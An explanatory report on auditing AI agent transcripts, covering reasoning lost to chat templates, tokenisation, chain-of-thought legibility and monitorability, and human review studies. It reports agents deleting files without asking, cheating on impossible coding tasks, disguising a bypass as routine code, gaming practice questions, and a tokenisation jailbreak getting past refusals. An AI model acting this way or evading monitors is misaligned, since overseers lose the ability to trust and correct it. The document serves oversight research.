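
### Reasoning that the agent could no longer read

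Several templates also delete reasoning. By default, those for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that the model wrote before the most recent user message. In an ordinary chat this saves space, since the model has already answered the earlier question. But some harnesses deliver tool results as user messages. LMSYS gives the example of Terminus-2, a harness for command-line tasks, which sends everything the terminal prints as a user message. Each time the agent runs a command, the template therefore drops the reasoning that led to it. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training an agent to work in a terminal for more than 300 tool calls per task, describes the same problem.

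Suppose that in the archiving job, the agent sees the list of files and reasons that it should leave two of the 14 reports alone because they look unfinished. It then creates the archive folder. The terminal's response arrives as a user message, so the template drops the reasoning from the agent's context window, and the agent copies and deletes all 14 reports. If the log keeps every message as the model first wrote it, the decision to spare two reports is still there. A reader who didn't know that the reasoning had been dropped would probably conclude that the agent had overruled itself, or that its stated reasoning had never been sincere. Compaction can mislead a reader in the same way, but it tends to leave an entry in the log, whereas a template deletes reasoning as part of its normal operation.

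Whether this deletion happens depends on the template and its settings. LMSYS's training software turns it off, and some newer models have an option to turn it off. To know what the agent could still read at each step, a reader therefore needs the exact template and settings, or a copy of the input to each step.

### What was written and what was read next

If a harness rebuilds the whole input from messages at every step, the model can write one token sequence and later read a different one for the same text. It might write [a][b] at step 5 and read [ab] at step 6, because the harness stored the text "ab" and encoded it again. An investigator who re-encodes the log with the same tokeniser and template will then get the right input for step 6 but the wrong output for step 5. If the harness had kept the original tokens, the investigator would get both wrong. To restart an agent partway through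 a run, an investigator therefore needs to know how the harness built its inputs as well as what the messages contained.

A single changed token matters for exact reproduction because the model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it. In the toy vocabulary, a model might start with [ab] with probability 0.5 and with [a] with probability 0.3, and follow [a] with [b] with probability 0.2. If it wrote [a][b], the probability of that output was 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An auditor who starts from the text "ab" will compute the probability of [ab] instead and get 0.5, which is more than eight times too high. The probability that the text begins with "ab" is the sum of the two, 0.56. The model may also give the next word different probabilities after [ab] than after [a][b], so a rerun could diverge there even if everything else about it were repeatable.

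Reproducing an agent's behaviour depends much less on having the exact tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks using text split at random into non-canonical tokens. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. A few changed tokens in a log of 30,000 are a far smaller change, so an agent that deleted files without asking in 13 of 20 runs would probably do so about as often when run from re-encoded text. This is less certain for logs in some languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect of non-canonical tokens varies considerably with the language, the model and the task.

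Deliberately chosen splits are an important exception. Dong and Qin cite work by Geh and colleagues in which an unusual tokenisation got a model to comply with an unsafe request that it refused in the canonical encoding. A person reading the log of such an attack would see an ordinary harmful request and an unexplained failure to refuse it. If an investigator then sent the same text to the model, the tokeniser would produce the canonical version and the model might refuse every time. The attacker would need to give the model token IDs directly, which is easy with an open-weight model but not through an interface that accepts only text.

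Template errors can change a model's behaviour without any attacker. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which vLLM recognised only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls by Kimi K2. The post traces this to three incompatibilities between the model's template and vLLM. One was a missing setting, which left the marker for the start of the assistant's turn out of the prompt. The user's messages were the same with and without the marker, so a message log would not have shown why the model was performing badly. An investigator who reruns a transcript with a slightly wrong template could wrongly conclude that the original behaviour does not reproduce.

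### Recording the IDs

The remedy is to save the token IDs the model read and wrote. Hugging Face puts the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The harness can still decode the model's output to determine which tool to run, but it builds the next input from the original IDs. It encodes only the new tool result and appends it to them. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that works this way.

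For this to work, adding a tool result must not change how the template formats the earlier messages. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families and found that 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template failed because it put an empty reasoning block before the latest tool call and removed it once a result followed. A one-line edit fixed it. Yang and colleagues used a somewhat different set of corrections, checked 1,402 samples, and found that none of the tokens they used for training had changed.

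When a harness rewrites the history partway through a run, it causes fewer problems for auditors than for trainers. Trainers prefer to treat a long run as one continuous sequence, and NVIDIA calls training on rewritten histories an open research question. Auditors only need to see what the model had at each step, and they can if the log holds the input and output token IDs of every call to the model, even where a template or a summary had removed something.

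Auditors can also use recorded token IDs to sort the mismatches. LMSYS's software compares the tokens from a run with the tokens that the template would produce from the message log. It first checks that the special markers match, then decodes the tokens between them and compares the text. It accepts a different split of the same word but flags missing reasoning. An auditor could use a comparison like this to find places where the log might mislead a reader, without looking through hundreds of harmless differences.

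The token IDs take little storage. At four bytes each, the IDs for a run of 33,000 tokens take 132 kilobytes. If the run had 50 steps of equal length and the log stored the whole sequence so far at every step, they would take about 3.4 megabytes. Recording more of the model's internal state takes much more space. Yang and colleagues also save which of the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, processed each token, because small numerical differences can change that selection on a rerun. These records take about 48 megabytes for 33,000 tokens.

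Access to the token IDs is a bigger obstacle. Since version 0.10.2, anyone who runs a model with vLLM can request the IDs of both the prompt and the response. But *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training models inside existing harnesses, notes that providers' interfaces may return only text, structured tool calls or reasoning fields. Providers that hide their models' reasoning also have a reason to withhold its IDs, since anyone with the vocabulary could decode them. When the IDs are unavailable, the best substitute may be a program that imitates the model's template. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training agents, publishes a library of such programs for open-weight models, but a customer of a closed model would have to guess at the template.

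Some log formats can now store token IDs. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common format for agent logs, added an optional field for the IDs of the model's output in version 1.3 and another for the prompt in version 1.4. Transluce provides a way to import these logs into Docent, its program for reading transcripts. Because the fields are optional, a valid log may contain no IDs, and in NVIDIA's version of the format the fields are empty by default. Harbor can produce ATIF logs from Codex and Claude Code, but those agents normally use hosted models, so the ID fields will presumably often be blank.

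### IDs belong to one tokeniser

A token ID is a position in a particular vocabulary and has no meaning outside it. In gpt-oss, token 200006 marks the start of a message, but the Qwen models that Dong and Qin tested have only about 151,900 tokens, so that ID doesn't exist for them. Qwen marks the start of a message with token 151644. That ID is too high for Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and in gpt-oss it stands for an unrelated piece of text. Some low IDs have the same meaning in both Qwen and gpt-oss, such as 17 for the digit "2" and 13 for a full stop. Decoding a log with the wrong vocabulary could therefore produce a few correct characters in the middle of nonsense.

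Some models share a tokeniser. The three Qwen models in Dong and Qin's study use the same vocabulary, as do Llama 3.1 and a version of it that DeepSeek trained further. An investigator could move token IDs between such models after checking that they also use the same markers. For other models, the investigator must first turn the IDs back into text with the original tokeniser, so a record that contains only IDs becomes unreadable if nobody has kept the vocabulary.

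Plain text can be passed between models that use different tokenisers. An investigator can give the instruction "Ask before deleting anything" to Qwen, Llama or gpt-oss, and each model's tokeniser will split the words in its own way. Likewise, a model that reads a transcript from another company's model receives the same words, even though the tokens differ.

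## Is the reasoning that agents write understandable?

An agent's raw reasoning, when the provider discloses it, is usually readable prose. But some models lapse into gibberish, and even clear reasoning can be wrong about why the agent acted or leave out what the reader was looking for.

### Legible, faithful and useful

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a hypothetical model whose output is faithful but in French, and a monitor that doesn't understand French. (A monitor is a second model that reads the first one's output and looks for a particular kind of behaviour.) The reasoning is illegible to that monitor. By contrast, the archiving agent's remark about duplicates was legible but possibly not faithful.

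A third property is whether the reasoning is useful to a monitor, which Guan and colleagues call monitorability. They define it as the monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can provide useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. Suppose the archiving agent writes "I'll delete the originals to free up disk space", although it would have deleted them from an empty disk too. The stated reason is wrong, but a monitor that reads it can still predict the deletion and stop it. An investigator who wants to prevent the next deletion needs the real reason, and would be misled by the stated one.

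Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody can look up a model's real reasons. But researchers can change the input and see whether the answers change. If a hint in the prompt shifts the answers and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. OpenAI saw this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, which a reader would have found clear and probably convincing.

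### When reasoning turns into gibberish

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude), and four were non-reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. An AI grader scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. Jose also split a long chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each graded separately to show how legibility changed along the way.

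In that example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out how many organic products a reaction of bromobenzene can yield. Its reasoning started in plain English, which scored 1. A chunk that scored 5 included the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where the name of a Finnish composer replaces part of a chemical's name. In a chunk that scored 8, the model reached its answer between a remark about Mom and several words run together. Jose considers text above 5 fairly hard to monitor.

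Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes wrote text like this, but always returned to clear prose for the final answer, so someone who read only the answer would not have noticed. Reinforcement learning is probably the cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to train R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. Models also wrote more garbled text towards the end of their reasoning and on harder questions, where readers most need help. The effect of difficulty remained after Jose adjusted for the greater length of reasoning on hard questions.

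A strong reasoning model can write legible reasoning, as the Claude models did. Jose suggests that they may have had less reinforcement learning aimed at long reasoning, since reasoning improved their scores less than it improved other models'. Anyone repeating the comparison would need Claude's raw reasoning, because a summary written by another model would be legible even if the original wasn't.

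### Does the gibberish do any work?

Jose tried to find out with two experiments on QwQ. In one, he cut off each chain of thought where it first became illegible (a score of 6 or more), marked the reasoning as finished, and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%, for example from 50 with the full reasoning to 68 without it.

This suggests that the model was using the illegible text. But the experiment removed everything after the cut, including any clear passages, and made the model answer early, so accuracy would probably have dropped somewhat even if all the missing text had been plain English.

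In the other experiment, Jose collected 100 answers to each question and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. Hard questions produce more gibberish and more mistakes, so comparing answers across questions could make gibberish look harmful even if it had no effect. Within each question, the correlation between legibility and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, and it averaged 0.061, which is close to zero.

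These results are evidence against the most alarming explanation, that models have developed a private code that is better for thinking than English. If they had, garbled reasoning should have led to more correct answers than clear reasoning on the same question. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that the gibberish is just noise from unstable training. If it were noise, removing it should have done little harm to performance. One experiment found that removing it did hurt performance, but that experiment has the problem described above.

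Jose leans towards an intermediate explanation called vestigial reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards every token on the way to a correct answer, including those that contributed nothing. If a nonsense phrase often came just before a useful step, the model could learn to rely on it to reach that step. The phrase would have no meaning, but deleting it could still make the model perform worse.

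Garbled reasoning may also contain a few meaningful words. A mostly inscrutable passage from OpenAI's o3 includes the word "watchers", which o3 used in other suspicious passages for the humans overseeing it. A monitor with this information could flag the passage for a closer look. But for most garbled text, nobody can tell which words matter.

A cleaner experiment would remove only the garbled stretches, but the edited text would be unlike anything the model writes and might confuse it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* mentions an alternative suggested by the researcher Fabien Roger, which is to train one copy of the original model on the unedited outputs and another on the same outputs with the gibberish deleted, then compare the two.

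### Trying to cause gibberish in training

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects* mainly describes an attempt to produce illegible reasoning deliberately. The researchers took two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on maths problems under different settings. xAI's model Grok 4 Fast scored the legibility of the reasoning from 0 to 100.

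A high sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The researchers thought that a model might find strange but effective ways of reasoning by chance, which training would then reinforce. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for randomness, several runs on grade-school problems kept or improved their accuracy while the reasoning filled with code fragments and words in other scripts. This hardly happened at 1.3 or without the extra reward. On a larger set that included harder problems, nonsense appeared even without the extra reward, and some of it remained when the researchers lowered the temperature to 1.

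The models still wrote their working in English, however. In a problem about saving up for an $800 phone, the model subtracted a $240 trade-in, divided the remaining $560 by $80 a week and got 7 weeks, with junk between the readable steps. In another, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting", where any reader would guess that the Fs stand for "I". The models seemed to have learned to ignore the junk they wrote.

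Training often includes a divergence penalty that keeps a model close to the version it started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at a single position is Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)), summed over every token *t* in the vocabulary, where *p* is the new model's probability and *q* the old one's. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. In some runs, the researchers reversed the penalty to reward the model for differing from the old one. In many cases, the model solved the problem in clear steps and then printed hundreds of repeated symbols, which is about the easiest way to earn that reward. When they asked one model why it kept repeating itself, it mostly went back over the problem. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models' output often stayed legible even with the penalty reversed.

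**Length budget.** The researchers also hoped that a tight length limit would make the models reason in shorthand, but the models wrote shorter ordinary sentences or stopped reasoning. After long training with a budget of 50 tokens, one model mostly stopped doing useful calculation and adjusted its text to be exactly 50 tokens long. In a run where the budget shrank gradually, responses fell to about 180 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from a peak of 80% to 47%. The limit made the reasoning less informative but not hard to read. One commenter on the write-up reported that a penalty for straying too far from 1,000 tokens did produce strange language in a training run on forecasting questions, but the commenter had since deleted the logs.

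None of these runs clearly produced gibberish that the model needed, which seems to conflict with Jose's result. The difference may come from the tasks. A small model can solve grade-school arithmetic in a few plain sentences, but the science questions take long reasoning, and the later parts of it are the most garbled. Another commenter suggested that models first pick up gibberish by accident and learn to use it only after more training, so the two studies may have examined models at different stages. The researchers also think models could learn to use gibberish in longer runs. Their results are mildly reassuring about small models but provide little evidence about large ones.

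### Whether a weaker reader can use it

A grader can call reasoning clear even when the person or model that has to work with it can't follow it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could follow a stronger model's reasoning. They gave a weak model the opening part of a stronger model's correct solution and checked whether it could finish the problem. They repeated this with longer openings and grouped the results into 50 steps, from 2% to 100% of the solution. The stronger model's transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy across those steps.

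Suppose the weak model succeeds once it has seen at least 80% of one solution, but needs only 20% of another. It succeeds at 11 of the 50 steps with the first solution and 41 with the second, for scores of 0.22 and 0.82. A solution that jumps to its conclusion near the end gets a low score even if every sentence is good English.

The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open-weight models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The readers were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Here are six of the 12 models, with rank 1 for the shortest reasoning and for the highest transfer utility:

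| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only −0.39. The paper's abstract says the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, but this is true of GPT-OSS-120B and not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1. Length correlates more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Models that write more give a weak reader more to work with. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73) after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed similar when they left out the openings that already contained the correct answer.

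DeepSeek-R1 ranks third here, although it produced the Sibelius passage. The two results are compatible because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, and reasoning gets more garbled on hard questions.

They also had weak models judge whether a stronger model's solution was right, including some solutions where a larger model had inserted a mistake. In maths, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility and caught somewhat more of their errors. On the logic puzzles with inserted mistakes, they raised fewer false alarms but were no better at catching the mistakes. On the science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small model that can check a line of algebra still can't check a chemistry claim it has never learned, however clearly the stronger model wrote it. A human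 auditor would have the same trouble with an agent's notes on an unfamiliar codebase. These results are all correlations, so they don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its mistakes easier to catch.

There is much less evidence about human readers. Roytburg and colleagues tested none, and they acknowledge that legibility for people could differ. They cite Bhambri and colleagues (2025), who asked people to verify whether reasoning was interpretable. Other studies they describe used AI judges, even one that defined legibility as whether a human could read and follow the text. When a study reports that a model's reasoning is legible, it often means that another model rated it so. Such ratings are a reasonable check for gibberish, but a poor guide to whether a person could find the decision to delete 14 files in 30 pages of clear prose.

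### What monitors can learn from newer models

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called the ability to monitor reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". OpenAI has since published regular measurements of this ability, based on tests that Guan and colleagues designed. Some tests add a hint to the prompt and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. Others use maths and physics problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model followed one. In a third kind, the outcome shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

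The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so it allows comparisons between models.

Early results were encouraging. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning generally made it easier. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions and answers. Monitorability didn't decline materially on average over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, but it did decline in some cases. For example, on science questions where a hint gave away the answer, the models' reasoning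 became shorter and less informative to monitors during training.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint. This improved monitoring, mostly because of the new reasoning the models wrote before replying. The replies themselves revealed less. An auditor who can query the model and read its raw reasoning may therefore be able to recover some information missing from a transcript.

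Another reason for confidence was that models had little control over how they reasoned. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test that pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often kept failing after noticing their mistake. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't tailor it to mislead a reader either.

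GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because short reasoning is easier to control than long. Astra followed instructions on how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When OpenAI asked for alternating upper- and lowercase letters, Astra worked through an entire physics problem that way. Control increased during reinforcement learning for Astra, but fell by a factor of more than ten for a small open-weight model in an earlier experiment. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increase, and is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly.

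More control doesn't necessarily mean less monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test. However, OpenAI measured both for Astra and found that monitorability had fallen.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states this openly. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The system card also reports a substantial decline in tests without that instruction, so the overview could give the false impression that ordinary use is unaffected. The main reason for the decline is that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which leaves a monitor with little to read. When OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on longer reasoning of similar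 length, most of the gap closed, but it persisted on a test about destructive actions and on the health questions with a patient's opinion.

On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when both wrote equally short reasoning. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for separating innocent from suspicious reasoning, and partly to Astra's wording. Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol more explicitly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this wording was necessarily deliberate. A reader could understand every word of Astra's description and still miss that it was bypassing the constraint. Monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra.

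Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol has the same chance on one that takes 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When a task needs no written reasoning, the transcript may show only the agent's actions. Harder tasks should still leave some reasoning in the transcript, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

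The institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Its raw reasoning is generally still understandable, and the institute expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context. That assessment used single exchanges, and the institute has preliminary evidence that Astra may reason less legibly in the later turns of a multi-step task, where an agent on a long job does most of its work.

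## How well do people understand a long transcript?

Even if an agent's reasoning is clear throughout, someone still has to read it. A careful reader can learn things that test scores don't show, but few people have time to read a long transcript in full, and readers often miss errors in the parts they do read.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose a company tests the archiving agent with an automatic check that all 14 old reports are in the archive folder. The agent would pass whether or not it asked before deleting the originals.

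Kirgis and colleagues argue that a credible test of an agent must include log analysis, the systematic study of its inputs, actions and outputs. They collected cases of misleading scores. Some agents solved cybersecurity exercises by finding the answers on blogs, while others failed tasks because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict. Even an accurate score can be a poor measure of how useful an agent would be. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems. In other logs, agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

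The paper's main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a second model plays the customer. The test's usual measure, pass^5, estimates the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models, starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed. AI judges and then people checked whether the agent was at fault. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Average pass^5 was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the flawed tasks.

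Those two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Because the search started with tasks that agents failed, it was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them, so 40.0% may be too high. But Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same errors, which makes the main finding more credible.

Models with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models, had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the airline's policy in tasks where the customer pushed for an exception.

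One objection to analysing logs is that test designers should write better tests instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another objection is that only outcomes matter. That may be true of a single job, but a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave on other jobs, and an agent that deletes files without asking when copies exist may do the same when there are none. The most practical objection is cost. Kirgis and colleagues reply that analysing logs costs less than running more tests, but that depends on AI systems doing much of the reading.

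### Fifty hours per million tokens

An agent can take thousands of actions and write millions of tokens on one task. If a token is about 0.75 English words and a person reads 250 words a minute (both rough assumptions), one million tokens takes 50 hours to read. At that speed, the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed with Transect would take 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks. Transcripts also contain code and file listings, which people may skim or have to read much more slowly than prose.

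In practice, people read selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the accounts agents give of their own work, cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing all of it. If the archiving run had 600 entries and a reader opened 30 at random, they would have a 5% chance of opening the one that deleted the files. A search for "delete" would find that entry immediately, but only a reader who already suspected a deletion would think to run the search.

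### What the reader is trying to do

How well someone understands a transcript depends on what they need from it. A reader of the archiving run might want to find a fact, such as how many files the agent deleted, or explain how the agent went from copying files to deleting them. To judge whether the result is right, they would have to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. Detecting a concealed flaw is a different task, because someone has made the record look honest.

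In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors AI help and 90 minutes with each record of a human researcher's work. The auditors' suspicion ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), which means they rated a falsified record as more suspicious than an honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

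Other studies compared ways of displaying ordinary agent runs. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) and *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) mainly asked people to find things and explain what had happened. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked them whether the agent had done the task correctly.

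| Study | Finding a fact | Following the sequence | Judging the result | Detecting a concealed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

### Finding facts and following the steps

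AgentGUI displays a run as a feed of labelled actions, with a timeline and separate views for files and terminal commands. Zhao and colleagues, who built it, compared it with the standard viewer for Hermes, an open-source agent. They recorded four Hermes runs lasting 19 to 40 minutes. In two, the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other two it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. The researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent spent its time, which files it produced and what went wrong. Each of eight participants read one run in AgentGUI and a different one in the standard viewer.

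Participants answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145, or about 22 minutes instead of 35 for a full set of 15. For three of the four runs, answering a full set with the standard viewer took longer than the run itself.

Eight people is a very small sample. One scored only 50% with the standard viewer, while the other seven averaged about 84%, so a single person accounts for a good part of the accuracy gap. To test each difference, the researchers considered all 256 (2^8) ways of swapping the two displays' labels within participants. Eight of the 256 gave an accuracy gap at least as large as the real one (*p* = 0.031), and six gave a time gap at least as large as the real one (*p* = 0.023). These results would be unusual if the displays were equally good, but they are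 weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for other people, especially since the participants had similar backgrounds.

The participants also had more help than an auditor would. They got guidance on where to find the relevant information, and they knew from each question what to look for. In one prompt-writing run, the agent broke its instructions by putting the answers to its practice questions into the final prompt. It scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. Someone who can find a file when asked might still overlook cheating like this if no one asked about it.

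Yan and colleagues report a similar improvement with VibeTrace, their program for drawing a coding agent's run as a graph. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of about 100. Some questions asked why an error had happened, which requires more than looking up a fact. But participants saw only excerpts, so they didn't have to search a whole run for the part that mattered.

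VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, which helps people find bugs but could mislead someone checking for misconduct. When the archiving agent deleted the originals, the command succeeded, so VibeTrace would not have marked it as a failure.

The researchers also watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace on longer jobs. These users generally looked for answers to specific questions rather than trying to reconstruct the whole run. One opened three failed steps, then read the agent's closing summary to find out why they had failed. This saved time, but it meant relying on the agent's own explanation.

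### Judging whether the agent got it right

Wu and colleagues tested their program, Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph of connected steps. The reader can open any step to see what went in and what came out. Twenty regular users of AI agents took part in 46 sessions. In every session they had a chat display with the prompt, a progress checklist and the final output, and in half of the sessions they also had the graph. The chat display gave very little information about the process and didn't include a full log, so the researchers didn't compare the graph with the same information in a plainer format.

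The graph helped participants understand what the agent had done. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without the graph, and recalled 94% of the main steps instead of 78%. They also correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions (65%), compared with 7 of 23 (30%). The size of the benefit depended on the error:

| What went wrong | Correct judgements with chat only | Correct judgements with the graph |
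|---|---|---|
| The prompt mixed up which articles to post and which to file | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out one of three spreadsheets | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent added customer reviews that were already in the spreadsheet | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

In the first two tasks, the agent did what the prompt asked, but the prompt was wrong. Participants judged 10 of 11 of these sessions correctly with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. When the agent itself was at fault, they judged only 5 of 12 correctly with the graph and 2 of 11 without it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that even with a detailed view of the run, people missed most of the agent's own errors.

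Errors were easiest to see when they changed the shape of the graph. The missing spreadsheet showed up as a missing branch. The fictional place did not affect the order of the steps, so participants could only catch it by reading a job applicant's CV and questioning the location. A graph of the archiving job might help a reader notice that the agent did not ask the user anything before the deletion, but it would look normal if the agent had copied the wrong 14 files.

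Participants did best when they compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output. Those who did this were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the agent had done the job properly. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to spot errors, so the study doesn't prove that telling everyone to cross-check would help as much.

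Every task in the comparison contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, and the study can't show how often the graph would lead people to reject good work. An auditor would need to know this, because most runs may be fine, and people will soon ignore an auditor who raises too many false alarms.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included both correct and wrong answers, and got a less encouraging result. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent browses the web for a user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

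In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps alongside screenshots and summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, which only three of the six people affected noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

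The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made it easy to see that the agent had visited a sensible website, but it didn't prompt anyone to check whether the agent had read the right price there.

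For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full step-by-step record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
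| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
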